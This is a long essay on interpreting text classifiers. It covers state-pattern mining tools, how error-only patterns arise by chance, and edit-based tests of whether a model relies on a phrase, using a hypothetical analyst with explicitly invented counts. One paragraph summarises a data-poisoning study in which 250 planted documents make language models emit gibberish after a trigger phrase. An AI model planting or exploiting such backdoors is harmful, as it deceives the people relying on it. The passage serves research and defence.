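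The phrase that first takes the probability past the threshold doesn't always raise it the most. If the probabilities were 0.10, 0.45 and 0.52, LISA would choose the third phrase, which added 0.07, over the second, which added 0.35. Gupta and Schütze tried thresholds of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and kept 0.5 because it gave the most salient and interpretable patterns when they inspected them by hand. All four thresholds give the same phrase for the demolition sentence, but they may give different phrases for sentences in which the probability rises gradually.

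The method also attributes the prediction entirely to the last phrase read. For "courtyard of the castle", it extracts "of the" as the pattern for the part-whole relation. "Of the" occurs in sentences about almost anything, so the network presumably also used "courtyard". In a sentence about a person's birthplace, the probability reached 0.59 at "born in" and then fell to 0.52 at the next step.

LISA uses only sentences that the network classified correctly, so it can't find phrases that lead to errors. Gupta and Schütze describe its output as patterns the network relies on, but they left it to future work to corrupt the phrases and see whether the prediction changes.

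DeepSeer and LISA could usefully be combined. An analyst could cut DeepSeer's traces wherever the probability changes by more than, say, 0.3 in one step. The list would then include large shifts that don't cross 50% and leave out small ones that do.

### What a state sequence stands for

A sequence of state numbers means nothing to a reader on its own, so DeepSeer lists the phrases that produced it in the training data, sorted by frequency. For 13 → 9 → 9, the list includes "hypocrisy", "suck it up", "ignorant of" and "suck and blow".

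None of these phrases is a good name for the pattern. "Hypocrisy" is an accusation, "suck it up" tells someone to stop complaining, and "ignorant of" can be neutral, as in "ignorant of the rules". Calling them all insults would be a guess about what the classifier has grouped together. Another possibility is that this network tends to enter state 13 when a comment turns hostile and then stay in state 9 for the next few tokens. The pattern would then describe a stage in reading the comment rather than a kind of phrase. This is plausible because DeepSeer cuts the traces where the prediction changes, so many pieces start just after a change.

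To name a pattern after a word, it would help to know how much of the pattern's use the word accounts for and how often the word triggers the pattern. Suppose that 13 → 9 → 9 occurs in 400 sentences, that "hypocrisy" occurs in 50, and that 40 sentences have the pattern at that word. Those 40 are 80% of the sentences with "hypocrisy" but only 10% of the sentences with the pattern. "Hypocrisy" would then be a reliable trigger but a poor description, since the pattern occurs at other words in the remaining 90%. Wang and colleagues give the phrase counts but neither total, so these shares are unknown for the real pattern.

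People who read the phrases and pick out what they have in common often disagree. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed computer science students groups of images on which an object detector did badly. Two algorithms designed to find such groups had produced them. Three students described each group in words. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, and all three gave different ones for 30%.

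It seems best to name the pattern by its state sequence and list the most common phrases beside it, with their counts. An analyst who shortens this to "the model has learned hypocrisy" is making a claim about 400 sentences based on 40 of them.

### Patterns found only among errors

For the second list, DeepSeer splits the training sentences into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. It runs the top-k miner TKS on each group, keeps a pattern if it "only occurs in the misclassified inputs", and sorts the remaining patterns by frequency. Alice's classifier is 95% accurate on its 100,000 training sentences, so it got about 95,000 right and 5,000 wrong.

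"Only" could mean that the pattern occurs in none of the 95,000 correct sentences, or just that it is missing from the top-k list for those sentences, even if many of them contain it. Wang and colleagues don't say which meaning they used. DeepSeer's code is public, so readers can check it before interpreting the list.

The difference is large. Suppose k is 20 and a pattern occurs in 400 of the wrong sentences (8%) and 5,700 of the correct ones (6%). If the cutoff for the top 20 is a support of 7.5% among the wrong sentences and 6.5% among the correct ones, the pattern is in the top 20 only for the wrong sentences. Under the loose reading it is an error-only pattern, although the classifier is wrong on 6.6% of the sentences that contain it, compared with 5% overall.

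The strict reading has the opposite problem. The 20 most frequent patterns among 5,000 wrong sentences are likely to be common states that also occur in thousands of correct ones, so nearly all would fail the test. The analyst would need a very large k to reach patterns rare enough to be missing from the correct sentences, and rare patterns are the most likely to be there by chance.

Alice's examples, "...", "!!!" and "???", seem to fit the loose reading better, because it's hard to believe that none of 95,000 correctly classified comments contains an ellipsis. But they don't settle the question, because the patterns are state sequences, and "..." may follow several paths through the states, only one of which is confined to errors.

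### How many arise by chance

Under the strict reading, the number of accidental finds is easy to estimate. Suppose first that errors fall on sentences at random, at a rate of 5%. A pattern that occurs in two unrelated sentences is then error-only with probability

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

If a model gets 5% of sentences wrong, a pattern that occurs in exactly two sentences has a one in 400 chance of appearing only in errors by chance alone. Among 100,000 such patterns, about 250 will be error-only for this reason. Having that many rare patterns is not unusual when 105 million patterns are possible. For a pattern in n sentences the probability is 0.05ⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows.

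| Sentences with the pattern | False finds per 100,000 patterns, 5% error | False finds per 100,000 patterns, 50% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12,500 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6,250 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 3,125 |
| 10 | almost none | 98 |

At a 5% error rate, a minimum of five sentences makes chance finds negligible, but the last column shows that this minimum is too low for some patterns. Errors rarely fall at random, and a classifier trained mostly on positive comments will tend to miss the toxic ones. Wang and colleagues don't break the errors down by class, but suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 are toxic comments that the classifier called positive. It is then wrong on half of the 7,938 toxic comments and on only 1% of the rest, so the error rate for a pattern that occurs only in toxic comments is 50%. With 100,000 such patterns, the minimum would have to be at least 17 sentences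 to bring the expected number of chance finds below one.

The calculation also assumes that the sentences are unrelated. People copy and paste comments, and if the classifier mislabels one copy it will mislabel the other, so the probability for the pair is 5% instead of 0.25%. A misclassified pair of 30-token comments shares up to 110 unbroken patterns of two to five labels, and many more if the miner allows gaps, so fragments of one copied comment could fill a top-k list. Removing duplicates before mining mostly fixes this.

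Checking the patterns on the test data can remove most false finds. If each of the 250 false finds in the table also occurs in two unrelated test sentences, and the error rate there is 11%, only about three of them (250 × 0.11²) will again occur, by chance, only in sentences the model gets wrong. Patterns that really cause errors should mostly pass this check.

### What an error-only pattern says about the cause

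Under the strict reading, the punctuation list is evidence against Alice's explanation that there is a spurious correlation between punctuation and tone. If a classifier learns from its training data that "!!!" goes with toxic comments, most of the training comments with "!!!" must be toxic, so predicting "toxic" for them would usually be right. If the classifier is wrong every time a pattern appears, it has failed to fit that part of the training data. This could be because the labels are wrong, the comments are rare, or the classifier follows some other cue.

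Shortcuts of the kind Alice has in mind are easier to find in the list of patterns that go with one prediction, or in data where the correlation no longer holds.

Under the loose reading, the list could include a shortcut, but also anything else that is common in difficult comments. Suppose that 18% of comments containing "???" are toxic, compared with 8% overall. With the error rates assumed above, the classifier would get about 10% of the comments containing "???" wrong (0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1%), twice its overall error rate, even if it ignored the punctuation. In that case, removing the question marks from the training data would change nothing. A fairer comparison is whether the classifier misses a larger share of toxic comments with "???" than of toxic comments without it.

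Patterns that accompany errors can be misleading. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) compares the most frequent four-action sequences in successful and failed runs of three coding agents, which are language models that work through programming tasks by running tools. Failed runs of one agent, RepairAgent, contained many unbroken series of attempted fixes. But RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or has to stop, so its failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful ones 22. A 40-step run contains 37 four-action sequences and a 22-step run contains 19, so the repetition may be a result of not having succeeded yet rather than the reason for failing.

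Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, could control for task difficulty because 19 agents had attempted the same 500 problems. They turned each of 9,374 runs into a sequence of 13 symbols, with different symbols for a clean edit, an edit that produced a syntax error, a passing test and so on. When they compared each agent's failed runs with its successful ones, the failed runs were longer. When they compared runs on the same problem, the failed runs were shorter. Hard problems lead to both long runs and failures, which is enough to make length and failure correlate in the first comparison. The second comparison also has a weakness, because better agents may take more steps. Agents that gathered context before editing, and those that put more work into testing, consistently succeeded more often.

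A failure predictor can appear accurate just by knowing which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor could assign a 10% risk of failure to every run of the first task and 90% to every run of the second, without looking at the runs. It would rank a random failed run above a random successful one 90% of the time, counting ties as half, but it would do no better than chance within either task. On larger collections, such predictors scored up to 0.945 overall and 0.5 within a task. Most monitors that do look at the run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task early in the run.

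An ordinary classifier always gives the same prediction for the same comment, so Alice can't compare successes and failures on one input. The closest substitute is to compare sentences with the same label and similar length, or to edit one comment and see whether the prediction changes.

### Describing errors without requiring "only"

Keeping only patterns that never occur in correct sentences is too strict. This rule would drop a pattern that occurs in 300 wrong sentences and 100 correct ones but keep one that occurs in two wrong sentences and no correct ones, even though the first is far more useful.

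In *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021) instead look for a small set of patterns that are more common among a classifier's errors than among its correct predictions, or the reverse. In their method, PREMISE, the patterns are sets of words, so "how, many" matches any question containing both words in any order. A pattern can also include alternatives, such as "what" with any one of "color", "colors" or "colour".

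PREMISE judges a set of patterns by how well it compresses the data, using the minimum description length principle. The saving comes from the imbalance between the groups. Recording that a word occurs in a particular sentence means picking that sentence out of 100,000. If the word occurs only in the 5,000 errors, there are 20 times fewer sentences to choose from, which saves log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits per sentence. Naming one word from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, so a word that occurs only in errors must appear in at least four sentences before adding it to the set shortens the description, and in more once the rest of the encoding is counted. A word that occurs in 300 errors and 100 correct sentences also saves many bits, so PREMISE can keep it.

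Fisher's exact test, with a significance threshold of 1%, serves as an extra filter. The threshold is not corrected for the number of patterns tested, and a pattern that occurs in only two sentences, both errors, would pass with a p-value of 0.25%. Hedderich and colleagues rely on the compression score to reject such chance patterns.

The first tests of PREMISE used two systems that answer questions about images. The older system, Visual7W, chose the right answer from four options 54% of the time. In 28,032 questions, PREMISE found 29 patterns linked to its errors and 26 linked to its correct answers, while a miner that tests each pattern for significance found 575 patterns and a decision tree gave 4,309. The error patterns included "how, many", "what" with "color", and "on, top, of", which suggests that the system struggled with counting, colours and position. For LXMERT, the newer system,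 PREMISE still found the counting patterns but not those for colour and position.

Patterns linked to correct answers also revealed a fault. The system usually answered questions containing "clock" and "time" correctly because the reference answer was a placeholder for words missing from its vocabulary, and it had learned to produce that placeholder. DeepSeer's list would miss this fault because it covers only errors.

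The other test used a system that finds names of people, places and organisations in text. It scored 0.93 (out of 1) on the kind of news text it was trained on and 0.61 on a broader collection. PREMISE summarised the errors in 190 patterns after about four hours on an ordinary computer. Anchors, which explains predictions one at a time, took several days on a graphics processor and gave 4,100 patterns, many of them redundant. Some of the 190 patterns described problems in the data. "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" appeared because the collection includes Bible passages whose names nobody had labelled, so the system was marked wrong for finding them.

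Hedderich and colleagues then tested whether the patterns were useful by training the system a little further on 250 training sentences, five containing each of the 50 best patterns. The score rose to 0.67 on average over 20 repetitions, while randomly chosen sentences raised it to 0.62. This is good evidence that the patterns identify where the system needs more data. It doesn't show that the words in a pattern cause the errors, because sentences with "Wall Street" in them also contain a lot of other financial text.

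Johnson and colleagues' study of images shows why it matters to check descriptions on new data. They collected new images matching the students' descriptions and counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on its images was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual. Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for one algorithm, 49% for the other and 35% when the students had seen only a random sample of errors.

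The number of images in a group that matched its description had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the algorithms select errors. A tool may show 20 photos of broccoli on pizza that the detector missed and leave out the many that it found. An analyst who sees only the misses will conclude that the pizza causes them. Alice has the same problem when the tool lists only the comments containing "!!!" that the model got wrong.

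### What the user study measured

In Wang and colleagues' study, each of the 28 graduate students used either DeepSeer or LIME on one recurrent network, either the Quora or the AG News classifier. They had 30 minutes to explore the network and answer questions about its behaviour, then 10 minutes to explain five wrong predictions.

| Result | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights into the model, whole group | 53 | 21 |
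| Sound explanations of five errors, per person | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| The same, Quora only | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| The same, AG News only | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Words correctly blamed for errors, per person | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed for errors, per person | 0.9 | 3.5 |

The differences are large for such a small study, and the ones Wang and colleagues tested were statistically significant. DeepSeer's users reported more mental effort than LIME's, with a median of 5 out of 7 compared with 4, but took about as long on both tasks.

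The error task is a better comparison than the questions about the whole model, since LIME is designed to explain single predictions. But two of the researchers produced the reference answers by inspecting the network's hidden states and the training data. DeepSeer displays a summary of those states and LIME doesn't, so DeepSeer's users had access to the kind of evidence that defined a correct answer. A true explanation based on other evidence could have been marked wrong. The researchers who scored the answers could probably also tell which tool a student had used, since DeepSeer's users often mentioned states.

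The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the pattern lists from that of the rest of the tool. DeepSeer's users had the state diagram, the running predictions and the two pattern lists, while the LIME group had none of these. Nobody used a version of DeepSeer without the lists, although Wang and colleagues suggest switching off features as future work. Nine of the 14 DeepSeer users found the pattern lists useful, compared with 11 for the state diagram and all 14 for the running predictions.

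Several of the best explanations came from following a single sentence. One student noticed that "football" pointed the network towards sports until "UK" appeared, when the network moved to a state related to world news and stayed there. Noticing this requires the running predictions and the trace, but no mining. DeepSeer's users did as well on AG News as on Quora, even though the 40 states agree with the network least often on AG News. They may have relied mainly on the running predictions, which come from the network itself.

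Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) used PREMISE in *What's the Difference?* to find words that differ systematically between two sets of texts written by language models. To test whether seeing such a pattern helps people, they asked 50 participants to compare two groups of ten short texts, with or without the relevant pattern on screen. In one task, the two groups described harvests in Kansas and Kenya, and the only systematic difference was the crops. Without the pattern, 25% of participants found this difference, and fewer than 60% found the difference in the other task, about a doctor's gender. Seeing the pattern raised the success rate in both tasks, and more so for the crops.

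In the harvest task, 54% of participants also reported differences that weren't systematic. People readily see patterns in small samples of text, which is a good reason to give them counts. However, every pattern shown in this study was correct. Some of the patterns in Alice's list will be accidental, and neither study measured how often people believe accidental patterns.

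## Testing whether the model relies on a pattern

Mining and ranking can show that a pattern is frequent and is associated with certain predictions, but not that the model has learned it as a rule. The model may ignore the pattern, respond to something else that occurs alongside it, or rely on it only in the dataset where the analyst found it. A model can also depend heavily on a pattern that is too rare to appear in any top-k list.

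### Patterns that the model ignores

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI (follows, contradicts or neither). A language model proposed 625 patterns, and ten remained after filtering and statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava then rewrote sentence pairs to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and measured how this changed the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar transformer with stronger pretraining.

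BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Five of them appear below. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.86 | Yes | Yes |
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | Yes | Yes |
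| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" in one and "nothing" in the other | Contradicts | 8.05 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | No | No |

Of the ten patterns, both models relied on the one with the weakest association, and neither relied on the one with the strongest. The two models had the same training data, so mining that data would give the same description of both.

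The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing that pattern lowered the predicted probability of "contradicts" by 7.4 percentage points, apparently in BERT, close to the 7.9 points for negation. The pattern probably failed because it is too rare for the effect to be statistically significant. It occurs in 1% of contradictions, or about 17 of the contradictions in the 5,000 pairs that Ravuru and Srivastava used for discovery. The middle rows are more convincing, because removing those patterns changed RoBERTa's predictions by less than 3 points in all three training runs.

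They also tested 13 groups of sentiment words, such as "bad" and "worst", on BERT models trained on two sentiment datasets. No group passed. Removing the words changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.26 points on one dataset and 0.67 on the other. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the models have learned to ignore these correlations, which seems too strong. Each edit had to preserve the label, so removing "worst" from a negative review had to leave some other sign that the reviewer disliked the film. BERT can evidently predict sentiment without any one of these groups, but it may still depend on sentiment words in general.

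A pattern can also predict the labels well without the model relying on it. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained the same small transformer on SNLI twice. The model trained on both sentences scored 89.4%, and the one trained on only the second scored 61.6%, while guessing would score 33.3%. The second sentences therefore contain clues to the label, but the model that reads both sentences may not use them.

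### Patterns that accompany the real cue

Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their tests on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, much like Alice's data. Their edits normally remove all the listed patterns in a comment at once. Interjections and exclamatory words looked important under these edits, which lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points. When the edits removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.068).

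Most of the 24 points therefore probably came from other patterns in the same comments. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot", along with whatever accompanied them, lowered the probability by 67 points. Interjections may still have a small effect of their own, since the p-value of 0.068 was just short of significance.

The same could easily be true of Alice's "!!!". People who insult others often use exclamation marks, and a classifier that responds only to insults would still give more negative predictions for comments with "!!!".

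### Patterns that hold on one dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave BERT sentences from four collections. For single neurons in its last layer, they read the ten sentences from each collection that activated the neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940", and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket.

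An analyst with only the Quora data would have called the neuron a song neuron and had good examples to support the label. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets of top sentences, compared with only 14% of random sets of sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions in BERT's vector space, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful.

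Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the collections occupying separate regions of that space. Each collection's top sentences therefore come from a different region, and sentences in the same region tend to resemble each other anyway. DeepSeer's abstract states have the same weakness, because the phrases listed beside a state all come from one training set.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next word are less prone to the illusion. It draws each neuron's examples from at least two parts of a varied text collection, which is an easy precaution to take with state patterns too.

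Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found a similar problem with frequent sequences of parts of speech, such as "adverb, verb, proper noun, verb", which are closer to the patterns a miner returns. They trained OLMo-2 language models further on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia, in which each kind of fact (the country a place is in, for example, or the genre of a work) had its own sentence structure. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual structure, but only 40% when the same kinds of facts appeared in a structure that belonged to another kind.

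The training data was artificial, and its one-to-one match between facts and structures made the model unusually likely to learn the shortcut. Results varied among models without this extra training. On a sentence-pair task, switching to another domain's structure lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 61% to 46%, but Llama-4-Maverick's only from 84% to 81%. A pattern that one language model relies on may therefore have very little effect on another.

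### Rare patterns that the model relies on

Frequent sequence mining could not find the best-known shortcut in this kind of model. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI predict that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all of the second's words. This rule correctly predicts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly predicts that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge".

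The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the assumption gives the right answer for half of them. Four models, including BERT, were almost always correct on that half. On the other half they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three language experts averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, so the questions were answerable.

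Only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs (0.6%) have a first sentence that contains all the words of the second. Of these, 2,158 are labeled "follows" and 261 have another label. No phrase recurs across the pairs, so a token miner would return nothing, however low the minimum support.

Whether this counts as a rare pattern is debatable. Full overlap is rare, but looser overlap is common. Ravuru and Srivastava found more than two shared words in 88.5% of the pairs labelled "follows". The models may have learned a general link between shared words and "follows", in which case HANS tests the most extreme form of that link.

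Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training set, is a cleaner example. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to make language models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents were 0.00016% of the training text. An analyst who mined a random sample of one document in a thousand would have a 78% chance of seeing none of them.

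### Ten phrases and a fact-checking model

Smit tried to connect frequent sequences to the behaviour of ExPred, a model that reads a claim and some evidence from Wikipedia and predicts whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. ExPred was trained on a version of FEVER with only those two labels.

Smit first split the roughly 98,000 training claims into a refuted set and a supported set and mined each for unbroken phrases of one to four words. Phrases on both lists counted as neutral, and phrases on only one list became candidate shortcuts. The supported list left out phrases with a support below about 0.27%. If that threshold applies to the supported claims, a phrase could occur in almost 200 of them and still be missing from the list. A phrase on only one list may therefore still occur with both labels, and DeepSeer's error-only patterns have the same ambiguity.

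Smit selected ten phrases from the candidates and reported three numbers for each. The first two are the phrase's confidence with the human labels, which is 100% for all ten, and its confidence with ExPred's predictions. The third is how often the prediction flipped when Smit replaced the phrase with wording meant to reverse the claim and kept the evidence the same.

| Phrase | Label | ExPred predicts that label | Replacement | Predictions flipped |
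|---|---|---|---|---|
| is incapable of being | Refuted | 94% | was in a | 78% |
| has only ever been | Refuted | 99% | has also been | 62% |
| does not have | Refuted | 85% | does have | 83% |
| is exclusively | Refuted | 99% | is | 60% |
| is not a(n) | Refuted | 100% | is also a(n) | 74% |
| has yet to | Refuted | 100% | has acted | 90% |
| is only a(n) | Refuted | 99% | is not a(n) | 77% |
| was unable to | Refuted | 95% | was in the | 76% |
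| was incapable of | Refuted | 97% | was nominated for | 89% |
| There is a | Supported | 90% | There is not a | 89% |

(Smit's discussion attributes the 60% rate to "is only a(n)", but the table gives 60% for "is exclusively" and 77% for "is only a(n)".)

The high percentages in the third column can't show that ExPred relies heavily on the phrases, although Smit reads them that way. Every claim with one of the first nine phrases is refuted, so the share that ExPred predicts as refuted is its accuracy on those claims. A perfect fact-checker that compared each claim with the evidence and paid no special attention to the phrase would score 100%. The lower end of the range also provides little evidence, because Smit kept only phrases with a confidence of at least 85%.

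The 83% flip rate has a similar problem. Changing "does not have" to "does have" reverses the claim, so evidence that refuted the original will usually support the new one. A model that understood the claim and the evidence would therefore change its prediction. A model that looked only for "does not have" would probably change its prediction too, because the phrase is gone and most claims in the data are supported. The flip rate is compatible with either model.

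Several swaps also add a cue for the opposite label. "Was in a", "was in the" and "acted" are all on Smit's list of phrases found only in supported claims, so a flipped prediction could come from removing the original phrase or from adding the new one. Some replacements must also produce ungrammatical sentences. For example, "The actor has yet to win an award" becomes "The actor has acted win an award", which has no clear correct label.

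The strangest result comes from replacing "is only a(n)" with "is not a(n)", because both phrases go with refuted claims. If the evidence describes someone as a singer and an actor, it refutes both "is only a singer" and "is not a singer". A model should therefore keep its answer whether it understands the claims or relies on the phrases. Yet Smit reports that 77% of the predictions flipped. Either ExPred does something else, or there is a mistake in the experiment or the table.

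Smit's study therefore finds phrases that are good candidates for shortcuts, but it does not show whether ExPred uses them. It also has no control edit, such as rewording a different part of the claim, to show how often any edit changes ExPred's answer.

### Two edits that separate the explanations

There is good reason to suspect a shortcut in FEVER. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa reached 79% accuracy on FEVER with two labels when it saw only the claim, compared with 92% when it also saw the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) counted some of the same phrases as Smit, but in the original dataset, which has a third label for claims with not enough information. They found that 90% of claims with "yet to" were refuted, as were 88% of those with "unable to". Smit's 100% is consistent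 with this if the remaining claims had the third label.

To find out whether a model uses such a phrase, the analyst needs an edit that would lead to different answers depending on whether the model relies on the phrase or on the meaning. Removal and reversal edits both work well. A removal edit takes out the phrase but keeps the meaning, so the correct answer stays the same. A reversal edit keeps the phrase but changes the correct answer.

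Schuster and colleagues use the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers". The original evidence is that Johnson played for the Lakers for 13 seasons. For the reversal edit, they wrote new evidence, "He played for the Giants and no other team."

| Version | Correct answer | Model that compares claim and evidence | Model that relies on "did not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim and evidence | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
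| Smit's kind of swap: "did not play" becomes "played" | Supported | Supported | Probably supported |
| Removal edit: "Johnson's career included no games for the Lakers" | Refuted | Refuted | Probably supported |
| Reversal edit: same claim, new evidence | Supported | Supported | Refuted |

The two models give the same answers in the first two rows and different answers in the last two. The removal edit is harder to write than it looks because "no" may also be a cue, so an analyst should check that the new wording doesn't contain another pattern from the list.

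Schuster and colleagues used the reversal idea to build a test set. For each of 239 pairs of claim and evidence, they wrote a contradictory claim and contradictory evidence, then matched both claims with both pieces of evidence, giving 956 pairs. Every phrase in a claim then occurs equally often with "supported" and "refuted", so a model that reads only the claim can do no better than guess. BERT scored 86.2% on the ordinary FEVER development set and 58.3% on the newly written pairs. Two older models fell from about 81% to 58.7% and 55.9%.

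These large drops can't be attributed to any particular phrase. The new evidence is often false, and BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so it may discount a new sentence that contradicts what it learned there, such as that Johnson played for the Lakers. This probably isn't the main cause, since one of the older models used only pretrained word vectors and still fell by 25 points. To test "did not" specifically, an analyst would compare the model's scores on pairs that contain it with its scores on the rest.

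The same approach works on language models. Shaib and colleagues kept the sentence structure and replaced words with their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?" instead of "Where is Paris located?". The 13-billion-parameter model gave the original answer 93% of the time, the same as when they used synonyms. When they filled the same structure with random words, accuracy fell to 13%, so the model wasn't ignoring the words altogether. Their best-known example, where a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", was not typical of this experiment.

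### A procedure with pass and fail criteria

The analyst should find candidate patterns on the training data and run every test on data not used to find them. The cut-offs below are judgement calls, and the analyst should choose them before looking at the results.

1. **Check the association where the pattern is misleading.** Take held-out inputs that contain the pattern but have a different correct label from the one it suggests. Compare how often the model predicts the suggested label for them with how often it does so for inputs that have the same correct label but lack the pattern. The pattern passes if the rate is higher and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Unlike Smit's confidence, this comparison can't come out high just because the model is accurate.
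2. **Make removal edits.** For at least 100 inputs, remove the pattern and keep the meaning. Also make a control edit to each input, which changes a similar number of words elsewhere. The pattern passes if removal changes at least 10 percentage points more predictions than the control edit does, and the interval excludes zero.
3. **Make reversal edits.** Keep the pattern and change the correct answer. If the model keeps giving the old answer much more often than its normal error rate, it is using the pattern as a shortcut. If it switches to the right answer, it may still rely on the pattern, but it also takes the context into account.
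4. **Repeat the tests on two control models.** One is an untrained copy of the network, and the other is a copy trained on the same texts with shuffled labels. A pattern fails if it passes in either of them.
5. **Repeat the removal edits on text from another source.** A pattern that fails here is not a learned rule.

A pattern can pass the first step even if the model does not rely on it. Ravuru and Srivastava used a similar check as a screen, and all ten of their MNLI patterns passed it for RoBERTa, but the model turned out to rely on only six. The first step is useful because it saves the work of writing edits for patterns that fail it.

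Their method of editing is a good one to follow. They wrote each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, so a computer could confirm that an edit had removed it. One language model (GPT-4o) wrote the edits, and another (Qwen3-32B) checked that the correct label had not changed and sent back rejected edits with comments. They counted the model as relying on a pattern if the edits lowered the average predicted probability by at least 3 points and a paired significance test confirmed the fall. When they audited 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. If the other six changed the label, a perfect model would change its prediction on those six too, so changes in around 6% of predictions are not evidence of reliance.

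The table shows what the results might look like for three of Alice's patterns. **All the counts are invented.**

| Invented results | "stupid enough to" | "!!!" | "more fake news" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless held-out comments with the pattern that the classifier calls negative | 24 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 18 of 40 |
| The same for harmless comments without the pattern | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Predictions changed by the removal edit | 58 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
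| Predictions changed by the control edit | 5 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Still negative after the reversal edit | 61 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 47 of 100 |
| Predictions changed by the removal edit, comments from another website | 54 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

In this example, the classifier relies on "stupid enough to" on both websites. It labels "nobody here is stupid enough to believe that" negative, so the rule it has learned is crude. "!!!" passes the first check, with 15% against 2%, but removing it changes no more predictions than an ordinary rewording does, so something else in those comments must be responsible. "More fake news" affects the classifier on the original comments but not on comments from elsewhere, so it should not be called a learned rule.

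A hundred edits are enough to detect large effects but not small ones. For "!!!", the difference between removal and control is one point, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +8. Alice could say that the classifier doesn't rely heavily on "!!!", but she couldn't rule out a small effect. An analyst who tests many patterns should also correct for the number of tests.

### The two control models

An untrained network is a useful comparison because some patterns come from the text and the architecture rather than from learning. In the synthetic experiment on hidden processes, clustering the activations of an untrained transformer recovered the true transitions almost as well as clustering those of a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found something similar at larger scale in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse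 autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe what each feature responds to and measured how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activate it.

In many settings, the scores for the random copies were similar to those for the trained models. When a trained model received random noise in place of its usual word vectors, the scores fell to about chance, so the measure does detect something, probably structure already in the text. Features of the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those of the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

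For state patterns, Alice could therefore label and mine the traces of an untrained copy of her classifier. If one of the resulting patterns covers largely the same phrases as 13 → 9 → 9, the original pattern reflects the wording of the comments and very little of what the classifier learned.

The copy trained on shuffled labels helps estimate how many false alarms the procedure produces. The text predicts its labels only by coincidence, so any pattern that passes the tests for this copy is a false alarm. If an analyst tests 20 patterns and two pass for the shuffled copy, they should expect about two false alarms among those that pass for the real model. Alice would need to balance the classes first. With 92% positive labels, a network trained on shuffled labels could predict "positive" every time, and then no edit would change its prediction and the control would never show a false alarm.

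Editing the text doesn't directly remove a pattern of abstract states such as 13 → 9 → 9. After each removal edit, the analyst has to run the network on the new text and confirm that the state sequence is gone. Many rewordings won't remove it, since different phrases can produce the same sequence. The analyst can also replace the hidden state itself, for example with the centre of a different cluster, and record whether the prediction changes. This tests the states instead of the words, but the network may never produce the replacement vector on real text.

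### Retraining without the pattern

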